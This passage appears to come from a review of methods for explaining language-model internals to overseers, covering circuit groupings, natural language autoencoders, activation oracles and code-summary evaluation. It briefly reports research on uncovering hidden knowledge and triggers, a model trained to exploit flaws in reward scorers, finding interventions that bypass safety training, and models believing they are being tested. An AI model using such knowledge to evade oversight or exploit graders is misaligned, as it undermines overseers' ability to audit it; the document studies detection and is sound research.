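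Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.25 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. The average scores for five of the circuits were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | System without its own experiments |
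|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than chance, but even the published groups scored no higher than 0.21, so heads that share a label are far from interchangeable. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

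The swap test could help a researcher choose the best of several groupings, but it can't check their descriptions. A group of interchangeable heads gets the same score whether its description is true or false, so an overseer would need to test the description separately. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, since swapping them would change very little.

### Answering an overseer's questions from a graph

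An overseer usually has a specific question about a model rather than a list of parts to explain. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that answers questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" by following connections in an attribution graph through several steps. The system uses existing language models without further training, and for each type of task it needs only written instructions and suitable tools, such as one for steering features.

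Tan and colleagues tested it on three tasks: detecting irrelevant features that influenced a classifier, uncovering knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, and finding interventions that bypass a model's safety training. On each task, it did about as well as or better than methods that were designed for that task and didn't use the graph.

This suggests that overseers could get useful answers without hours of expert analysis. But where the system only matched a method that ignores the graph, the result is weak evidence that the graph was necessary. An agent could also uncover hidden knowledge by guessing well, as with the running fraction. The task of bypassing safety training is a better causal test because the intervention has to change what the model does. An overseer who asks about spurious features and is told "yes" should therefore also ask which features the agents found and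 whether suppressing them changed the prediction.

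## Paragraphs generated directly from a model's activations

Agents like those in Circuit Oracle work from a graph of features that another method has already traced. A newer approach skips the circuit and has one language model take in another model's activity at a single point and write a paragraph about it. The best-known version is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It has a built-in measure of fidelity because a separate language model has to rebuild the activity from the paragraph.

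### How the round trip works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. An activation here is a long list of numbers, the residual stream at one layer and one token. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a new list of numbers.

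Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists:

loss = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

The researchers scale every activation to the same length first, so the loss ignores how strong it was. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖original activation − mean activation‖²

For example, if guessing the mean every time gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7.

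The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses. After this warm start, the fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the fraction rose, so good reconstruction doesn't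 require readable English or true statements.

These systems leave between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part could be noise, but it could also contain exact names and numbers, or information that the model can't put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. A small part of an activation can also determine the model's answer, and a description that missed it would still explain almost as much of the variance. Of the three Claude models they studied, Opus 4.6 had the lowest fraction of variance explained, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they revealed known information. The researchers warn that differences between the models make this result hard to interpret.

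### A state, not a circuit

Each paragraph describes the activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a paragraph might mention Texas. An overseer would learn that the activation contains information about Texas, but not whether "Austin" came from the Texas features, from the shortcut that bypasses them, or from both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses. They also can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

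In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such paragraphs help anyone predict what a model will do. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

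They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it was also given autoencoder paragraphs, activation oracles' outputs or labeled features from sparse autoencoders. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But the autoencoder paragraphs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

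This is strong evidence that the paragraphs leave out the causal link an overseer would need. The test is less informative about facts that don't appear in the prompt, because all the causes were in the conversation, which Opus could already read.

### What happens when someone shortens the paragraph

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about 5 million tokens of description. Someone has to condense that text before an overseer can use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to measuring how much information condensing loses, although they were looking for hidden codes in the text. They rewrote the paragraphs in several ways, gave the new versions to the reconstructor, and checked how much the fraction of variance explained fell.

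| Rewrite | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Change the order of the bullet points | Small drop |
| Paraphrase | Small drop |
| Translate into French | Small drop |
| Remove contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Cut to two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

The exact wording therefore matters little, and the researchers found little evidence of a hidden code. The loss from shortening comes mainly from missing content. This loss may have grown later in training, while the loss from the first three rewrites didn't. Few other experiments give the same reader both a full description of an activation and a short summary of that description. However, the reader is a network that learned from long paragraphs, so it may also handle short ones badly for reasons that wouldn't affect a person.

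Much of a description's length is unnecessary if the verbalizer is trained to be brief. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, penalizing length during training made the descriptions about 40% shorter, with a fairly small loss in reconstruction. Shortening a finished paragraph is riskier because the editor doesn't know which details the reconstructor uses.

Removing contradictions from a description may also remove useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three different real names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but some resemble "Grizzell", so together they may help the reconstructor approximate the original activation. An editor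 who kept only one name would make the paragraph more coherent, but it would be just as false and possibly less informative.

The details that help the reconstructor can also differ from those that help an overseer. In versions for open models, the paragraph has three passages, and the last describes the final token. Removing that passage ruins the reconstruction score, while removing the other two has little effect. Someone summarizing the paragraph for an overseer would probably keep the topic and drop a remark that the text breaks off at "exer". A lower reconstruction score therefore shows that a summary has lost information, but not whether an overseer needed it.

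### True themes and invented details

The paragraphs often contain confabulations, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the source. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For instance, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

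A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods. But repetition is only a rough guide, because the same verbalizer generates all the descriptions and could repeat a mistake.

A false claim shouldn't help the reconstructor, so deleting one should hurt reconstruction less than deleting a true one. This held on average when the researchers deleted claims one at a time, though deleting a false but relevant claim hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on individual claims.

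Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them, using the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B:

effect of a claim = reconstruction score − score after changing that claim to a false alternative

The full descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when Dingeto changed them. This is a lower bound because, in a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and fell sharply when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist and very little on any single fact.

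Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in their Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained the system on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source. Some of these claims may be guesses about upcoming text, which the preceding text can't confirm. The studies also used different judges, and the open models are less capable than Claude.

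A language model that saw only one of these descriptions still picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An overseer could therefore get a good idea of what a text is about from a description even when most of its individual claims are unsupported.

### An autoencoder that started with false statements

A robustness study from July 2026 tested how much the warm start matters. The study trained several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the guesses that Claude supplied. In one version, it asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

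They called a statement plausible if it was true of the text, and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the claims before and after the main training:

| Warm start | Variance explained, before | Variance explained, after | Plausible claims, before | Plausible claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training, the second system reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An overseer comparing their reconstruction scores would have had little reason to prefer either system.

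Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another version, every guess ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer copied this sentence at first but dropped it within 100 training steps, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false sentence that changes with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training can leave it in place.

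The false statements also contained some information. Even when Claude was told to invent everything, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the final token matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on only the last passage of each normal guess reached 0.67.

These experiments used one small, older model and a fifth of the training text that Anthropic had used. The Opus 4.6 version is much more truthful, even though its fraction of variance explained is lower, at 0.61. The study therefore doesn't show that Claude's autoencoders are mostly wrong about themes, but it does show that the reconstruction score couldn't be used to detect such errors.

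### Why a false sentence can score well

Suppose a model had only two possible activations, one for recipes and one for sports reports. If the verbalizer always wrote "sport" for recipes and "recipe" for sports reports, the reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild both activations perfectly. The fraction of variance explained would be 1 even though every description was false.

Dingeto found something similar in small models trained on made-up stories and marketplace scenes, where all the facts were known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor relied on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of claims about the affected facts that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The paraphrasing test could miss such a code because a good paraphrase of a false statement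 preserves the false claim.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from explaining what it does. They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words such as "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

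The confabulation studies only checked claims about the text, which anyone with the transcript can do. An overseer is more likely to care about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news", which can't be checked that way.

A better training signal might reduce the problem. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual loss can fail to reward true information. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In three open models, 61% to 73% of the resulting claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text, compared with 78% to 84% under the usual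 method. The descriptions were about as useful.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. One reconstructs the source text from the activation, and the other answers questions using that text. This recovered more information than earlier methods did, and a person can inspect the intermediate text. But the method recovers the target model's input, which an overseer with the transcript already has.

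### Causal edits and independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and don't claim that reconstruction proves them true. They test them in other ways, including by editing them. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

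The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, calculated the difference between the two rebuilt activations, and steered the model with it:

new activation = original activation + strength × difference

With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

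A second experiment avoids the objection that adding "mouse" to an activation might simply make the word more likely. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, not rewarded. Steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The setting is fragile, and the model's original behaviour doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

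Both experiments show that the descriptions identify something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that it doesn't confirm the rest of the description. The second result is consistent with a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. In the couplet example, the description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also contained the invented line "Wearing my white jacket", and the successful edit gives an overseer no reason to believe that line.

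Independent evidence can confirm a hypothesis suggested by the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language, which confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the autoencoder.

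The paragraphs' contribution is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the autoencoder paper to older Claude models and asked for likely causes. For each behaviour, the correct cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A paragraph can still help by showing which guess to investigate first.

The paragraphs seem most useful when the important fact is missing from the prompt. In one test, developers trained a model to exploit known flaws in how other models score answers, and AI agents had to work out why it behaved strangely. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that hidden behaviour added by narrow training is easier to find because it shows up as content with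 no source in the prompt.

Anthropic also uses the method in release audits, where independent checks can be harder to find. If a paragraph says that a model believes it is being tested, nobody can observe the belief directly. Researchers have checked indirectly by making prompts more realistic, and such statements generally became less common. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would give the same result.

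### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question instead of writing an open description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after an activation. The oracles matched or beat the best other methods on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, models hinted at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

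According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text rather than from anything the model worked out. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training models on facts about fictional people, then giving them prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained versions, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. Oracles can therefore recover some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong. They also don't learn to express uncertainty, so an overseer can't tell a guess from a confident reading.

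Predictive concept decoders, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe them, pass the activation through a small set of learned concepts before answering, which ties the answer to something a researcher can inspect. The concepts still need labels, which can be wrong in the same ways as labels for single features.

A question also gives the model answering it material for a made-up explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question changed scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An open description is generated without a specific question, so a mention of Russian there is better evidence than one in answer to a question about Russian. An overseer who needs to ask a direct question could word it in several ways, and also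 ask it about activations where the answer should be no.

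## One-sentence summaries of computer programs

Statements about a computer program are much easier to check than many statements about an activation, because anyone can read and run the code, but nobody can directly observe what an activation represents. Software engineers have worked on automatically generating short descriptions of code since about 2010, and they have tried many ways of scoring the results. Although the tools have access to the exact mechanism, their descriptions of it are often wrong, and the scores often don't reflect the errors.

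### One function and three summaries

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, discuss this short Python function:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]
```

The function belongs to a heap, which keeps a list arranged so that the smallest element comes first. If the list is empty, the function returns None, Python's value for "nothing". Otherwise it returns the first element.

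Suppose the programmer described the function as "Returns the smallest element, or None if the heap is empty." Researchers call such a description the reference, and the traditional way to score an automatic summary is to count the words it shares with the reference:

| Summary | Correct? | Shared words | Share of the summary's words | Share of the reference's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gives the lowest item, or None when the heap has no items" | Yes | 5 | 42% | 45% |
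| "Returns the smallest element of the heap" | Omits the empty heap | 6 | 86% | 55% |
| "Returns the smallest element, or zero if the heap is empty" | Wrong about the empty heap | 10 | 91% | 91% |

The percentages are the simplest versions of two widely used scores:

BLEU, single words = shared words ÷ words in the summary

ROUGE, single words = shared words ÷ words in the reference

The only complete and correct summary ranks last on both scores. The full BLEU score also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. The first summary shares no run of three words with the reference, so its full score would be zero.

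A programmer who trusted the second or third summary might add 1 to whatever the function returns. This works until the heap is empty, when the program crashes because Python can't add a number to None.

### How the scores compared with people's judgements

Researchers borrowed these scores from work on human languages, where BLEU measured the quality of translations. Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, checked them against the ratings of 226 people. When one tool outscored another by less than two points, people didn't reliably rate its summaries higher, although researchers often treated such small gains as progress. For gaps of two to five points, METEOR, a score that also gives credit for synonyms, was reliable, but BLEU was not.

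The ratings were noisy. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, re-examined the data and found that raters agreed only weakly about whether a summary covered the code's content. Agreement was about 0.2, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so no automatic score could have matched all of these raters closely.

Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, separated two questions that a single rating can mix up. They asked 30 professional programmers how similar an automatic summary was to the reference, and how accurate it was, for 210 Java functions. They then calculated how well each automatic score tracked the answers:

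| Score | Correlation with rated similarity | Correlation with rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 |

SentenceBERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, which helps with paraphrases. However, all three scores predicted similarity much better than accuracy.

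One reason is that the references were themselves flawed. On average, the programmers rated them less accurate than the automatic summaries, which came from a fairly basic tool. The tool tended to rephrase a function's name, which is a safe way to produce an accurate summary if the name itself is accurate. For `buildSpatialQueryString`, it wrote "build a query from the given string", which the programmers rated as accurate but incomplete.

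### Whether summaries helped programmers understand code

*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) tested understanding instead of asking for opinions. The 45 participants, 35 of them undergraduates, each saw ten Java functions with either human-written or machine-written summaries. They answered questions such as what would happen if a particular value changed, and four raters graded the answers from 1 to 5.

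Answers averaged 3.52 with human-written summaries and 3.40 with machine-written ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029) but small, perhaps because the participants could also read the code. An overseer who receives only a sentence can't check it against the circuit. The study had no group without summaries, so it didn't measure how much either kind helped.

The participants also rated each summary's quality, but their ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well they answered. BLEU and ROUGE scores correlated only slightly better, at 0.14 and 0.15. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), programmers said that summaries helped them understand code they hadn't written. They may be right, but given how poorly the participants' ratings tracked their answers, the programmers' opinion is weak evidence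 that they understood the code.

A coding task in the study suggests that readers are less likely to use something a summary omits. Participants had to write a missing function for a program that stored a network of connections in a table. The human-written summaries mentioned the table, and 75% of the participants who read them used it. The machine-written summaries didn't mention it, and only 20% of those who read them used it, although it was in the code in front of them. Stapleton and colleagues present this as an observation rather than a statistical result.

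The tool in this study is long out of date. In *COMCAT* (2024), developers understood code better with comments from a newer tool than with human-written ones, though they took about as long. Machine-written summaries can therefore be more useful than human ones, but any particular summary may still be wrong.

### Language models as judges

Researchers still use word-overlap scores despite the criticism. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, looked at ten papers from 2024 that proposed new summarizers and found that six used only word-overlap scores. They proposed showing a language model the code and the summary and asking it for a rating. On the data from Roy and colleagues, Claude's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, and at 0.46 when it didn't see the reference summary. The best embedding measure reached 0.43, which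 was not significantly different from Claude's result, and BLEU reached 0.28.

The advantage of judges is clearer when a summary contains a definite mistake. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, had ChatGPT write long summaries of Python and Java functions with at least one false sentence in each. Three language models proposed a rating for each summary's factual accuracy, and three people corrected the ratings. These are the average correlations with the final ratings for Python:

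| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.04 |
| Asking a language model for one rating | 0.40 |
| ReFEree, without related code | 0.40 |
| ReFEree, with related code | 0.46 |

For Java, SentenceBERT did better, at 0.26, but was far behind the judges. The comparison may favour language models somewhat, since they also proposed the ratings. Still, similarity to a reference seems a poor way to find false statements.

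ReFEree splits a summary into sentences and has a language model check each one for four faults: wrong names, wrong types of data, wrong behaviour, and irrelevant or unsupported claims.

score = checks passed ÷ (number of sentences × 4)

The last row of the table shows the benefit of also giving the judge the code that a function depends on. `get_min` returns whatever comes first in the heap, so "smallest" is true only because other functions keep the heap in order.

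The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. A three-sentence summary with one false claim about behaviour passes 11 of 12 checks and scores 0.92, even if the claim is about the behaviour a reader needs to know. The four faults don't include omission, so an incomplete summary such as "Returns the smallest element of the heap" could get full marks.

Ratings of summaries also depend on the judge. Crupi and colleagues compared five language models with nine people as judges of 1,163 summaries. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the people about content was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, while every smaller model scored below 0.2. But when GPT-4-turbo judged Java code, it accepted half of the incorrect programs. A judge that overlooks a bug will probably also accept a summary that overlooks it. Judges can also be lenient towards their own work. Robinson and Kummerfeld found that Claude gave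 its own summaries the highest rating in 92.7% of cases, though it did find faults in some.

### Rebuilding the code from its summary

In a round-trip test, one language model describes a piece of code, another writes new code from the description, and the researcher runs both versions. The test needs no reference or judge. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) proposed it as a way to evaluate models without human ratings. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) used an earlier version to check whether code for processing tables still gave the same output after being translated into plain English and back.

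Suppose someone changes the last line of `get_min` so that it returns the last element instead of the first, but a model still summarizes the function as "Returns the smallest element of the heap." For the heap [1, 4, 2], new code based on that summary would return 1, while the altered function returns 2. Comparing the two outputs shows that the summary is false.

The test is less good at finding omissions. The sentence doesn't mention empty heaps, but an experienced programmer or a language model might add a check for them anyway. The rebuilt function could then pass every test despite the omission. The 2024 paper acknowledges a related problem: the surrounding code can make the missing part obvious without any description. As with rebuilding an activation from a paragraph, a good result can come from the reader's knowledge as well as the words.

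Khatib and colleagues considered round trips but rejected them because the second model can make its own mistakes. If the rebuilt code differs from the original in one comparison or returned value, a researcher can't easily tell whether the summary was wrong or the model misread it.

### Planting a bug and checking whether the summary changes

Khatib and colleagues instead had a model explain a program, made a small change to the program that altered its behaviour, and had the model explain the new version in a fresh session. The model passed if a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations.

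GPT-4 described both the original and the altered `get_min` with the sentence "This method returns the smallest element in the heap", which is wrong for the altered version and omits the case where the heap is empty. In another program, the researchers changed a function so that it printed the contents of customers' shopping carts instead of their wallet balances, but left the word "Wallet" in the printed text. GPT-4 still wrote that the function printed wallet balances.

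The main comparison used 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each:

| Change | GPT-4 passed | GPT-5.2 passed |
|---|---|---|
| A different value, such as 2 instead of 1 | 58% | 92% |
| A different decision, such as "less than" instead of "greater than" | 44% | 88% |
| A statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| All 150 changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 is much better, though it still missed about one change in seven. Some of those summaries may have been too general to mention the part that changed, rather than falsely describing the original behaviour. For example, "Sorts the list" fits both a correct sorting function and one that handles an edge case badly. The researchers don't report how many failures were of each kind. The models wrote full explanations, and a single sentence would probably fail more often because it would leave out more of the changed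 details.

In over 48% of the cases it passed, GPT-5.2 also called the change an error, with phrases such as "will crash". This helps a reader who has no other summary for comparison. But Khatib and colleagues suspect that the model often notices a departure from a familiar algorithm rather than working out what the code does. That would help much less with an unfamiliar program, or with a circuit inside a neural network, which has no textbook version to depart from.

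Longer programs are harder. In a separate test with 324 changes, GPT-4 passed 76.5% of the time on single functions but 17.3% on programs that run several processes at once. The researchers didn't repeat this test with GPT-5.2, but they expect it to do better than GPT-4 and still do worse on complex programs than on short ones.

### Changing the names and keeping the behaviour

The planted bugs change what a program does while its names stay the same. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the names in programs with meaningless ones and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A summary that depends only on behaviour should then stay much the same.

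They used two kinds of program. The first were classes (groups of related functions) with descriptive names like those in everyday software. The second were solutions to programming contests, where names are often single letters. GPT-4o rated the summaries from 0 to 100:

| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, new names | Contest code, original names | Contest code, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
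| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

All four models did about equally well on the original classes, so those scores did not show how much each model relied on names. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a game of Minesweeper from names such as `MinesweeperGame`. Without those names, it described updates to a grid line by line and did not identify the game.

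A summary can be accurate and still get a lower rating, because the judge gave credit for explaining a program's purpose. A dull account of grid updates may even be more honest, since it contains only what the model could find in the code. But for a reader who needs to know what the program is for, much of the first summary's value came from the programmer's choice of names.

In another experiment, models predicted a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in the code. Changing the names reduced correct first answers from 85.7% to 76.1% for the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% for the contest code. Le and colleagues think that familiar names help models recall programs they saw in training. Ratings of contest summaries barely fell, but prediction accuracy fell most for contest code, so a good summary is weak evidence that a model can work out what the code will do.

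One of the contest summaries shows how this can happen. The function turns a word into a palindrome by comparing each letter with its mirror image and keeping whichever comes first in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "cac". The models wrote that it "converts a given string into a palindrome by modifying characters symmetrically", whether or not the code kept its original names. Le and colleagues count this as a success. But if the function kept the later letter instead, "cat" would become "tat" and the summary would still be true. The summary passes the renaming test but would fail the planted-bug test, because it leaves out the rule for choosing which letter to keep.

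Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 make deliberately scrambled code readable again, and found that wrong but plausible names remained. It also cites earlier work in which misleading names harmed smaller code models more than random strings did. Labels on groups of neurons could have a similar effect. If a group is wrongly labeled "medication safety deflection" on a diagram, a language model summarizing the diagram may repeat the mistake in more confident prose.

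### Programs that have lost their names

Most software reaches its users as a binary, a file of machine instructions. Compiling code into a binary usually removes the comments and most of the names. A reader of the binary version of `get_min` would see instructions that check whether a length is zero and, if it isn't, load the first item of a list. "Returns the first item, or nothing if the list is empty" would be a good summary. To write "smallest" instead of "first", the reader would have to find the other functions that keep the list in order.

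Summarizing binaries is closer to the position of someone studying a neural network, and language models that are small by current standards do it poorly. In *BinMetric* (2025), CodeLlama-7B scored 22% on this task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored 28.7%. DeepSeek-7B, a general model with less training on code, did slightly better at 30.4%. *BinMetric* suggests that the extra training on code may have made the model worse at writing English. If so, the scores partly measure how well a model writes and are a poor guide to how well it understood the binary. Larger models may do much better.

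Good examples for training and testing are scarce. According to *C-ing Clearly* (2025), researchers usually pair the binary with comments from the original code, or with a summary that a language model wrote from that code. Either way, the reference description can contain information that the binary doesn't. A model could lose points for an accurate description of `get_min` because it didn't guess the word "heap", or gain points by guessing it.

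### Where the comparison with circuits holds

Researchers can run a neural network, change one part and observe the result, as they can with a program, so they could apply both tests to summaries of circuits. To plant a bug, a researcher could alter an attention head, collect new measurements and check whether an automatic summary of the circuit changes. To test the effect of names, the researcher could replace the labels in an attribution graph with codes such as "group 14" and check how much of the summary remains. If the summary of the Dallas graph no longer mentioned going from a city to a state to a capital, that part probably came from the labels rather than the connections.

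Programs and circuits differ in what a summary should match. A program is its own complete specification. The four lines of `get_min` determine what it does with any heap, so a sentence that disagrees with them is wrong. A circuit, like the one for names in GPT-2, only approximates part of a model, so a sentence can match the circuit and still be wrong about the model. Only networks that researchers build from a known program come close to having a specification.

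Programs also respond more predictably to changes. If a programmer deletes the check for an empty heap, `get_min` fails on every empty heap, because no other line performs that check. In GPT-2, when the name mover heads are removed, backup heads make up for most of the loss. Someone used to reading summaries of code could easily expect the network to behave like the program.

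## What readers can predict and decide from short explanations

An accurate sentence about a circuit can still give its reader wrong expectations. Researchers must test this by giving people explanations and seeing what those people predict or decide. Such tests are common for simple models but rare for circuits in language models.

### Eighteen students and a circuit graph

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested circuit summaries on people who don't specialize in interpretability. ELIA is a web application that analyses OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways. One produces a graph of features, similar to the attribution graphs for Claude. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then generates a few paragraphs explaining the graph from a picture of it and a summary of its data. For the prompt "The capital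 of France is", the explanation described early layers that pick out terms about countries, middle layers that add geographical context, and late layers that combine everything into an answer.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the three analyses. Novices got 95% right, students with some experience of language models got 98%, and experts got 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system helped reduce barriers to comprehension.

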